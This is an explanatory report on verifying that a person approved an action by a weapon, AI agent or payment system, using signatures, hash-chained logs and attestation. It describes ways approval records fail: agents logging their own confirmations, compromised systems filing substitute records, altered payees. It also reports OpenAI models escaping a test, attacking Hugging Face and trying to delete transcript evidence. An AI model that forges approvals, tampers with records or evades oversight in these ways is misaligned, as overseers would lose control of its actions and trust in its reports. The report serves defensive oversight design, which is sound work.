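# Tamper-evident records and device attestation as proof that a person approved an action

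## What a proof of human approval must show, and to whom

Proof of human approval is evidence that a person gave recorded permission for a stated action before a machine carried it out. The action may be a weapon strike, a large payment or a step by an AI agent, a program that uses software tools on its own to finish a task. Laws, treaty proposals and company policies increasingly require such approval, and somebody has to check whether it happened. To make that check possible, researchers have proposed commands that the operator (the person whose approval the rule requires) signs with a secret key, logs that reveal tampering, protected recorders, and devices that report which software they are running. Proposals for weapons go back at least to Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot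 Arms Control. Most of the work on AI agents is much newer.

### Seven claims about one strike

An armed drone circles above a road, and its software marks a truck as a possible target. An operator at a distant console watches the video and presses a button at 14:02. A missile destroys the truck at 14:03. Months later, an inspection body receives a file containing the order, a signed approval and the two times. That file might support up to seven separate claims.

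1. A key signed. Someone or something used a certain secret key to sign the approval.
2. A particular person used the key: the operator whose name is in the file, and not a colleague or a program on the console.
3. The person approved this action, meaning this truck and this missile, and not "targets in the area".
4. The approval came before the action.
5. The action depended on the approval. Without it, the missile would have stayed on the drone.
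6. The person understood the action, including what the truck was and who might be near it.
7. No other action lacked approval. Every other launch that the rule covers had its own.

One can grade any method of proof by which of these claims it establishes. A valid signature establishes the first but not the second, since an operator may lend out the card that holds the key, and malicious software may use the card while it is in the reader. Gubrud and Altmann concede that tying a command to a particular person "is difficult", and they pursue the more modest goal of a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

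The third claim can fail even when someone clearly clicked something. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs a teaching case about a firm that states that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address after the agent's own chat window logs a confirmation. The firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission for that recipient and that file. The confirmation shows only that the interface recorded an event under an employee's account.

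An approval that precedes a launch does not prove that the launch depended on the approval. Suppose the drone's software had already scheduled the launch for 14:03 and would have fired whatever the operator did. Even if the operator approved it before then, a refusal would have changed nothing. Gubrud and Altmann rightly require the command's time stamp to precede that of the firing, but this only rules out commands that came too late to cause the firing.

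The sixth claim concerns what the approver understood, and Zhao and colleagues say plainly that no record in their scheme shows this. Yet campaigners for "meaningful human control" demand that a person understand, decide and answer for an action, not merely trigger it. The seventh claim is hard to prove for a different reason. It covers every launch, not just the one in the file, so a single unapproved launch refutes it. To support it, an inspector needs some assurance that no launch is missing from the records, and the records of the inspected party (the state or firm whose conduct is in question) cannot provide that assurance alone.

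It would help if files stated which claims they support and which they do not. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, describes records of changes to public registries in which each record lists both kinds of claim. A strike file could do the same.

### Hash, signature, log and attestation

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a record and that changes if any bit of the record changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. An hour of drone video gives a code of the same length. An inspector who holds only that code cannot reconstruct the video from it. Short, predictable records are less safe, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the codes. If the inspected party later hands over a file, the inspector can hash it and see whether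 the codes match. A match shows that the file existed in this form by the time the inspector received the code. It does not show who made the file, whether anyone authorised it or whether it is true, as Brömme (2026) stresses in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. A staged video can be hashed like any other. A hash that reaches the inspector at 14:10 shows only that the approval existed by 14:10, seven minutes too late to settle the fourth claim.

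A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. For example, an operator's card might hold the private key and a drone the public one. The operator approves "truck, north road, one missile, valid until 14:05", the card signs those words, and the drone's computer checks the signature before it releases the missile. If someone changes "truck" to "bus" on the way, the check fails. But it still passes if someone else used the card or if the screen showed the wrong picture.

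A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes to its entries, but it lets an inspector detect them. The usual construction is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records the order to launch a missile, entry 2 the approval and entry 3 the launch. The approval came at 14:04, after the launch, but someone later changes the recorded time to 14:02. This changes the hash of entry 2, which no longer matches the copy in entry 3. The log-keeper can hide the mismatch by recomputing entry 3 and everything after it, so the method needs an outsider who holds a recent hash from the chain, called a checkpoint. The chain protects integrity, which means that nobody has altered the recorded entries. It doesn't protect completeness, which means that every relevant action was recorded, because a launch that nobody logged leaves the chain intact.

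Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which hardware and software it is running. When the operator's console starts, a chip inside it can hash the approval program and sign the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The inspector compares that hash with the hash of the version experts examined earlier. If a technician has installed a version that approves every target by itself, the hashes differ. This matters because the other three tools protect a record only once it exists. Brömme points out that a compromised system could suppress the real exchange and file a harmless substitute, which would then get a valid hash and a valid place in the log. Attestation provides some evidence that the program that wrote the record can be trusted, but doesn't show that a person was sitting in front of it.

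### Why inspecting the software in advance does not settle the matter

Inspectors cannot see from the outside whether an armed drone can fire without a human command, so they cannot rely on the simpler method of examining and certifying it before use. A similar inspection could work for a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings, as Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible*. But around 40 countries already had armed drones by then, and Altmann did not expect them to give those up any time soon. The rule under discussion therefore permits armed drones and forbids only those that choose and attack targets on their own.

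The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval. Gubrud and Altmann describe a weapon that may already find, track and rank targets by itself and guide the attack once a person gives a "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. A drone that lacks those functions but has good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, allows that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone, but a vehicle with the link may be able to act alone too.

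Altmann concludes that confirming in advance that a drone needs a human command is "virtually impossible". The obvious method is to read the drone's code, but armed forces would almost certainly refuse this as too intrusive. If they agreed, inspectors would still find the programs hard to interpret, even when clearly written and documented, and a state with something to hide could scramble or encrypt the relevant part. If the inspectors did establish that the drone needed a human command, its owner could upload a different version after they left.

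Attestation weakens only the last of these objections, since a device could report at the moment of firing that it still ran the inspected version. If the permitted software contains both modes, the report would be accurate but would not show which mode the crew had chosen.

Gubrud and Altmann note, however, that a fully autonomous weapon good enough to matter in a war would need extensive development and testing, and that large programmes are difficult to conceal. Inspections and intelligence are therefore worth having. The argument is weaker for weapons just short of full autonomy, because an army may openly test everything up to the "go" signal, which leaves only a small remainder to test in secret.

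AI agents in ordinary firms raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because a firm may let an auditor read its settings. In the email case of Zhao and colleagues, the settings include an approval step and also let the agent write to any address. An auditor can learn from these settings what the agent could do in March, but needs records from March to tell whether a person approved the emails it sent.

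Gubrud proposed that inspectors check for a human decision instead of trying to prove that a machine lacks an ability, which would depend on code they may not be allowed to see. A human decision can leave traces, so if the rule requires an accountable person to decide on each use of force, inspectors can look for those traces afterwards. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", and Altmann's reply depends on moving verification from before the attack to after it. Such proof can expose a violation but comes too late to stop it, and it deters only a state that expects to have to open its records.

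### Who can demand what

The organisation that runs the machine can demand nearly everything, including full video, key registers, software versions and the operator's own account. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, according to Altmann. But an organisation cannot simply trust its own logs. Brömme cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, where outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Not everyone with a stake in an action needs the same record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving developers the detailed trace and auditors the policy versions, access rights and overrides, while people affected by the action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

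A court can usually order the parties before it to produce documents, and it can question the operator under oath. The limits on these powers differ by country and often protect military secrets. Because a court may have to hold an individual responsible, the second and sixth claims matter more here than in an internal review. Technical records alone do not establish who is legally liable. Zhao and colleagues distinguish finding that an email broke the firm's approval policy from deciding who is liable for it.

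Regulators work from statutes such as the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily. According to Zhao and colleagues, these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. Brömme notes that providers must also report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in certain severe cases. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it does not cover the drone strike. Zhao and colleagues object that, even for systems the Act covers, Article 12 does not specify which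 records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A firm might therefore keep the required log and still leave most of the seven claims unsettled.

A rival state has the least power to demand proof of human approval and the most reason to suspect forgery. For remotely operated weapons, Gubrud and Altmann propose that an international body hold hashes of the attack recordings and be able to request the originals later, but no treaty has created such a body. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but the states have put off deciding whether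 it will be legally binding.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). For now, a government that doubts a rival's account of a strike can rely only on its own intelligence and whatever the rival chooses to release.

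## Stating the rule so that records can settle it

Even with every file from both countries, an inspector could not check the rule that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, because neither government has said which military operations count as major or what a person must do to be involved in one. The firm's statement in Zhao and colleagues' email case, "a person approves every external email", seems more exact, but "approves" might mean clicking "yes" in a chat window or signing in to a separate system. A standing permission from January also might or might not cover an email in March. If the firm settles these points after seeing the records, it can choose the reading that suits it, and an auditor who chooses a stricter one will reach the opposite result from the same files.

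### Fixing the claim before anyone opens the records

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four elements in advance and the auditor can obtain the records it relies on. They adapted the idea from accounting, where a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence will be available before accepting a job under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts. The four elements for the email firm are as follows.

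1. Policy and version. Under policy P-7, version 3, each email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.
2. Actions and period. The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from 1 to 31 March 2026.
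3. Records and writers. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, through which all external email must pass, logs the deliveries.
4. Decision rule. The auditor and the firm agree beforehand which findings will lead to which verdict.

The new claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It does not cover emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential contract into the body of a message without breaking P-7. A customer who reads only the slogan would not know this, which is a good reason to publish the full claim beside it.

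A rule for the armed drone could take the same form. Each missile that a squadron's drones launch in March would have to fall within an approval that a signed-in operator gave before the launch. The approval would have to name the target, the weapon and an expiry time. The consoles would record the approvals, and the drones would record the launches. An inspector would quickly notice that both records come from the same armed force.

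The decision rule allows three verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one met the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that even one such action broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

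Some sets of records can never support a claim. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories of March that leave identical records. In one, an employee approved a certain email. In the other, nobody did, and the agent's software wrote the approval entry itself. Since the records are the same, any fixed rule must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history without an approval, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". So a firm cannot prove its approvals from records written only by the agent or the team running it. An independent record also fails if it omits a detail that the policy requires the person to approve, such as the recipient.

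The proof assumes that independent writers record accurately and that the audited party cannot alter their records. It also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, so it does not cover a borrowed card or a hijacked console. In the email case, the "independent" logs come from the firm's identity team and IT department. They may satisfy an internal auditor who doubts only the team running the agent, but a regulator who suspects the firm's management has less reason to accept them.

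### The email case, record by record

Zhao and colleagues use this case to illustrate the method, which they have not tested on a real agent. An auditor who has only the agent's settings must call the March claim undecidable.

The auditor first examines an email sent on 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment hash. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later. The recipient and hash match in all three records, so the email met P-7, though nothing shows whether Alvarez opened the attachment. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

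The email to the press address went out on 6 March, and the gateway confirms its delivery. It had a chat confirmation under Alvarez's account but no matching grant. If the authorization server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant, the email broke P-7 and contradicts the March claim. P-7 does not say how long before sending a person may approve a grant, so an auditor may also need February's log.

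The verdict depends on the policy the firm chose. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", but it leaves each organisation to decide which actions need a grant. If P-7 had accepted chat confirmations, the lack of a grant would not have made the press email a breach. The firm would still have gained little, because the agent's own interface writes the confirmations and no auditor could have used them to support the claim. The contradiction also doesn't show that Alvarez didn't want to send the email.

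A third email also has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have contained the grant, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. This gives firms an incentive to lose records, because losing the right hour of a log can turn a contradiction into an open question. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping, and they leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. A contract or treaty could remove much of this incentive by making the loss of a required record a breach, whatever the record contained.

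Finally, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The log may be incomplete even though it passes every integrity check. The extra email does not prove that the agent broke the policy, because a person could have sent it from the same account. The auditor could tell only if the gateway recorded which program sent each message. The press email contradicts the March claim however the auditor resolves these other cases.

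### How much one approval may cover

P-7 lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that asking for each document separately may encourage people to click without looking. An auditor can still check a batch as long as they can compare each email with the list. The same draft standard could make this harder, because its minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

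For weapons, Gubrud and Altmann want a treaty to require "a human decision for each single use of violent force". They would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly, but never attacks on people. Altmann later restated the rule as human control over each attack by an uncrewed weapon.

The US Defense Department's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses a broader unit. As Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One selection can cover many shots. If an operator selects a column of ten tanks and the weapon fires one missile at each, the file contains one approval and ten launches. This fits the US definition, but a strict reading of the single-use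 rule would require nine more approvals.

Each rule still needs to define its unit exactly. Gubrud and Altmann don't say whether two missiles fired at one truck are one use of force or two. Under the US definition, the record has to specify which targets belong to the group. If an ambulance joins the column after the operator selects the column, an inspector can tell that the ambulance was outside the approval only if the record preserves the positions or images of the original ten vehicles.

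The word "select" is also unclear. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the 2012 version of the directive did not make clear whether an operator must move a cursor onto the target or can just say "go" when only one group is in view. They suggest that a treaty could require one unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The two actions would also leave two entries for an inspector to find.

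An approval can be wider still. An operator might tell a weapon to search a stretch of road between 14:00 and 16:00 and attack any vehicle that matches a profile. According to Sari, it is unclear whether "target selection" then means the operator's choice of a category, the machine's discovery of a particular vehicle, or both. On the first reading, a state could truthfully say that a human selected every target, even though no human knew of the particular vehicles attacked.

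The difference matters under the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that operators must complete this check before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that target. If Sari is right, an approval covering a road for two hours proves that an operator set limits, but not that a person verified the truck. The launch time and position can show whether the weapon stayed within those limits.

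### What the law requires people to record

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring proof of human approval in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a camera feed with a database. Article 14 forbids the organisation using such a system to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

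These provisions are much more specific than the Act's general duty to record events. An auditor can expect the log to name at least two people who checked a match. But the log doesn't have to include the time of each confirmation or the action that followed. If police stop a woman at 14:03 because of a match, the log could name two verifiers without showing that they had confirmed it by then. The log may also name fewer than two people, because the Act lifts the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

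These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026). Biometric systems are among the uses that now have until December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

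Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. The bill would require each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system that uses AI to recommend or engage targets to keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and "human operator actions", in enough detail for a later review of compliance. The records would also have to cover the designated commander, the officer who answers for the engagement.

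But the bill does not require a separate approval for every attack. It makes a commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", and it permits weapons that select targets themselves within a set time, area and range of targets. The commander must review the situation before the weapon attacks targets outside its authorisation or expands its area significantly. For an attack within those limits, the only recorded human action might be someone activating the weapon an hour earlier. The bill helpfully specifies that a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a target group, but a particular model of tank does not.

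S.4697 also leaves much of the auditable claim unspecified. It calls for secure logging and protection against tampering, but it doesn't say who should write the records or require anyone outside the Defense Department to hold a copy. The department's own cleared personnel would audit the systems. The bill exempts certain fast defensive systems, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, from the record-keeping duty. If such a system put the truck on a target list, its part in the decision might go unrecorded.

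The Senate Armed Services Committee included a different proposal in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the proposal to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The proposal too would require records of target selection data and logic. It would also write into law the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. It adds practical requirements, such as a way for operators to intervene or stop the weapon, and inspectors can test for these more easily than for an appropriate level of judgment.

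An amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1* would authorise a pilot programme to evaluate commercial technology for authenticating "human authorization for consequential actions" and attributing it to a person. S.4697 would require a record of the operator's actions but does not specify how to prove that the operator took them.

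## Having a person sign one exact action

The most direct way to prove that an operator took a recorded action is to have the operator sign a full description of it and build the machine so it carries out only what the operator signed. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built such a system for AI agents, called Agent Step-Up. They kept its cryptography conventional because they wanted a sound design to compare with the approval steps developers already use.

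### One payment, from request to receipt

Suppose a customer's shopping agent wants to buy a jacket for $199.00 from Demo Merchant. The shop and price come from a sample in *Payment Mandate*, part of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Under Agent Step-Up, the agent cannot pay by itself and must ask a gateway, a program that runs on a separate computer and holds the payment credentials. In *SUDP* (2026), the closest earlier design, a custodian similarly uses the secret for one authorised operation, and the agent never receives it. If the gateway's policy requires approval, seven steps follow.

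1. Write the action in one fixed form. The gateway turns the request into a descriptor, a list of named fields with strict rules for order, spacing and numbers.
2. Hash the descriptor. The gateway stores the descriptor as a pending request and computes its SHA-256 hash.
3. Add a one-time number. The gateway picks a number that it will never use again and hashes it together with the descriptor's hash and an ID for this approval. The result is the challenge. The descriptor already contains an expiry time.
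4. Sign. The gateway contacts the customer's phone directly, without going through the agent. The phone displays the payment, checks a fingerprint or PIN, and signs the challenge with its private key.
5. Check the signature. The gateway does this with the customer's public key and keeps the signature as a receipt.
6. Consume the approval. When the agent comes back with the approval's ID, the gateway marks the approval as used. It does so in a single operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.
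7. Carry out the stored action. The gateway pays according to the descriptor it stored at the start. If the agent now sends different details, the gateway pays nothing.

Marking the approval as used before paying is safer than paying first. If the connection fails between the two steps, the customer may have to approve again, whereas paying first could result in paying the shop twice.

For the jacket, the descriptor might contain these fields.

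| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of action | payment |
| Payee | merchant_1 |
| Amount and currency | 19900 cents, USD |
| Purchase | hash of the order that the shop signed |
| Customer, session and agent | user-0001, sess-0001, agent-0001 |
| Source of the request | the customer, according to the agent |
| Issued and expires | 14:00 and 14:05 |

If the agent changes 19900 to 29900 or changes the payee after the customer signs, the hash changes and the gateway rejects the altered descriptor. Because the descriptor includes the order, the hash also changes if the shop replaces the jacket with a hat at the same price. Without that field, the customer's signature would be valid for either purchase.

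The fixed form matters because a hash depends on every character. Without it, two programs that list the same fields in a different order would compute different hashes for the same payment. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a related standard for online shopping, requires the same fixed form as Agent Step-Up for this reason. Decimals are a common cause of mismatched hashes. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimals from Microsoft's agent toolkit would hash differently in a checking program written in another language. That error would block a valid approval but would not let a false one through. AP2 avoids the problem by counting in cents.

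The same steps could work for the drone strike. The drone's computer would do the gateway's job, and the fields would name the truck, the missile and the expiry time. A short expiry is important because the scene can change after the operator signs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) notes that an expiry limits this risk without removing it. For example, if an approval is signed at 14:02 and expires at 14:05, a bus could stop beside the truck during those three minutes while the approval is still valid.

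In scripted tests with simulated approvers, Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks that begin after the approval, such as changing the payee or using the approval twice. All four succeeded every time against an approval that named only the agent's session, and none ever succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

### What the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues set seven conditions for a sound approval. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action the machine carries out. The approval must also expire and work only once. Trusted software must build the display from the action rather than the agent's description. Anyone with the operator's public key must be able to check the signature later. A standing permission must not extend to other recipients or larger amounts. Finally, the agent must not be able to get approval by sending requests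 until the operator gives in.

They then tested a model of the system with Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a security protocol or finds an attack that breaks it. The modelled attacker controls the agent, reads every message and can send anything to the gateway. Tamarin proved, for any number of sessions, that each payment follows the customer's approval of that same payment and that each approval works at most once. These proofs support the third and fourth of the seven claims about a strike, that the person approved this action and did so beforehand.

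The proof that the customer approved the payment depends on three assumptions. When Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack.

- The customer decides from the trusted fields. Without this, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while the fields show 500 to an attacker. The signature is still valid, and it covers the 500.
- Only the customer can register the first key in the customer's name. Without this, the agent registers its own key and approves its own requests.
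- The web page that asks for the signature shows the right payment. Without this, the page can show one payment and have the phone sign another, because the phone's signing function does not itself display what it signs.

An inspector should worry most about the second assumption. A signature proves which payment the key signed even if the page was dishonest, but it doesn't prove whose key it was if the registration was dishonest. A firm under inspection could register its own key under Alvarez's name and use it to sign any payment. The inspector therefore needs someone other than the firm to confirm which public key belongs to Alvarez.

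The proof covers a model of the gateway, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that run it. The model omits expiry times because each approval's unique ID already prevents reuse, so the proof does not show that the gateway rejects an expired approval. The proof also assumes that every payment passes through the gateway, and an agent with another route to the bank account could pay without approval.

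### Ten agent runtimes

Most developers use the approval step in a runtime, the software framework that runs their agent, instead of building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google ADK. They tested nine and inspected the tenth, OpenClaw, without running it. By their reading of the programming interfaces, none produced an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes stored an approval as an unsigned flag, in effect a "yes" in a file. Anyone who can write to that file can add one. Zhao and colleagues' proof implies that an auditor who has only that file cannot support a claim of human approval.

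Many of the approvals were also loosely tied to the action. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the one in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which rejects a resumed task if its details have changed. Google ADK passed in part, and four failed. In LangGraph and Agno, for example, a program with access to the paused task could change the payee and then send a plain "approve". An earlier report had described this flaw in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest release they measured. In five runtimes, returning the task to an earlier state let one approval trigger the action twice.

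The audit covers each runtime's built-in approval step, to which a careful developer can add signatures and expiry times. It excludes proprietary coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Still, a firm that says "a person approves every payment" and relies on one of these default steps probably has no evidence that would convince an outsider.

### The European rule for payments

European banks have to tie a customer's approval to a particular payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers payments that need strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. For a remote payment, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the bank may accept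 it only once. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

The code fails if the agent raises the price of the jacket to $299, but the rule lets it stand if the shop swaps the jacket for a hat at the same price. Batch payments are tied even less closely to what the person approved, because one code covers only the total and the list of payees. After a clerk approves a payroll, a colleague could swap two people's salaries without changing the total or the list. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) pointed out that a batch may contain thousands of account numbers, so the clerk is unlikely to check each one.

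The code also does not have to be the customer's own signature. Under the regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature, and the EBA has confirmed that the customer's device does not have to compute it. If the bank and the customer share the secret behind a code, the bank could have made the code itself. When Kodathala and colleagues modelled this arrangement in Tamarin, the approvals still matched the payments, but an outsider could no longer tell who had approved them. Such a code may be acceptable when the customer trusts the bank, but it is much less useful as evidence in a court case between them.

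A missing code does not prove a breach either, because banks may skip strong authentication for some payments of up to 30 euros, for payees on a list that the customer approved earlier, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. An auditor has to know which exemption the bank used.

A new regulation will replace these rules. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The agreed text keeps the link to amount and payee (Council of the European Union, *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations*, 2026). It also forbids banks from requiring customers to own a smartphone to authenticate, unless the customer has agreed to a service that works only through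 mobile apps. A bank that adopted a phone-based design like Agent Step-Up would therefore need to offer another method.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the payment companies the payee, the amount, the card and a hash of the shop's signed order. The hash closes the gap in the European rule because swapping the jacket for a hat changes the hash.

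AP2 has two modes. When the customer is present, software with no language model displays the final purchase, and the customer approves it. When the customer is absent, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, within limits that the customer approved earlier. In AP2's sample, the limits allow up to $200 at Demo Merchant for one hour, and the agent signs the $199 purchase 13 seconds after they take effect. Both modes end in a mandate for one exact purchase, so an auditor must check whose key signed the mandate before treating it as a person's approval of that purchase.

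AP2 lets an agent provider, the company behind the agent, sign even the limits in the customer's place if that company is on a trusted list. In the sample, the key that signs the limits is labeled "agent-provider-key-1". Such a signature proves that the company vouched for the customer's consent, which is weak evidence if the customer later disputes the purchase with that same company.

Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's checks rejected every attack they ran on the signed fields. Spending limits were less secure, because a budget holds across several purchases only if the developer stores and adds up the earlier ones. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget can both go through even if their total exceeds it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes how manipulated product data can mislead the agent before anyone signs, producing a valid mandate for a purchase the customer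 did not intend.

Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework it developed with Google. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, expects the two to provide evidence of "what the user actually approved". When the customer is absent, that evidence would cover the $200 limit but not the choice of jacket.

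### Who holds the key

What a signature proves about a person depends on where the key is and who can use it. A key on the operator's console is convenient, but malicious software there could display a false target and use the key. A smart card makes the key hard to copy, and the operator can take it home. Most cards have no screen, though, so the operator still has to trust the console's display. A phone has its own screen and lock, but also runs many other apps. The European rule requires banks to guard against this risk, for example by running the payment software in a protected area of the phone.

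Kodathala and colleagues put the key on a phone and compared this with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. The results were the same in 137 of 140 test conditions, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But they never tested an attacker who had taken over the computer's display, which is the main danger that a phone guards against. Their case for the phone rests on this danger and on the signature that outsiders can check. An organisation that isn't worried about this attack and doesn't need outsiders to check its approvals could reasonably do without the phone.

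A PIN or fingerprint check ties the key more closely to a person, and a fingerprint is harder for an operator to share with a colleague than a PIN. But the phone typically checks the fingerprint itself and reports only that the check succeeded. It may also accept a PIN instead, or another person's registered fingerprint. The inspector learns that somebody unlocked the key, and has to take the name from the firm's own list of who has which device.

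A rule can also require several signatures. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an agent that wants to release new software first gets an ID for that release. Separate services then sign statements that the tests passed, that at least two reviewers approved and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each signature covers the ID and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse a statement for another release. Armed forces already require two people for a nuclear launch. Two officers could similarly sign a strike order, each with their own key, though the second signature adds little if one officer has access to both keys.

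### How a valid signature can mislead

A signature traditionally certifies only that the sender knew a certain key (Gabbay, 2026, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*). A thief, or a colleague who has borrowed the card and PIN, can therefore produce a valid one. The usual safeguards are hardware that makes the key hard to copy, a check of the person at each signature and a quick way to cancel a lost key. The inspector also needs to know when the key was cancelled, to reject anything signed afterwards. Ordinary records may help more than cryptography against lending. If the staff roster shows that Alvarez was on leave on 6 March, a signature from Alvarez's card that day needs explaining.

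An operator may also sign in advance, for example by approving a whole shift's actions before it starts. A one-time number prevents this if the machine issues it only when a particular action is pending, because the operator has nothing to sign until then. Standing permissions allow approval in advance again. Agent Step-Up lets the customer tick "allow similar", but the permission covers only the same recipient and limits the amount, the number of uses and the duration. The option is still risky with a careless approver. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, where the approver accepted 30% of requests unread, an attack that tried to redirect a later message succeeded in 30% of trials without the option and in 70% with it.

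Reuse is easier to prevent, since the gateway refuses an approval it has already marked as used. But if a technician restores yesterday's backup, the gateway may lose that mark, and a short expiry then limits how long the approval can be reused.

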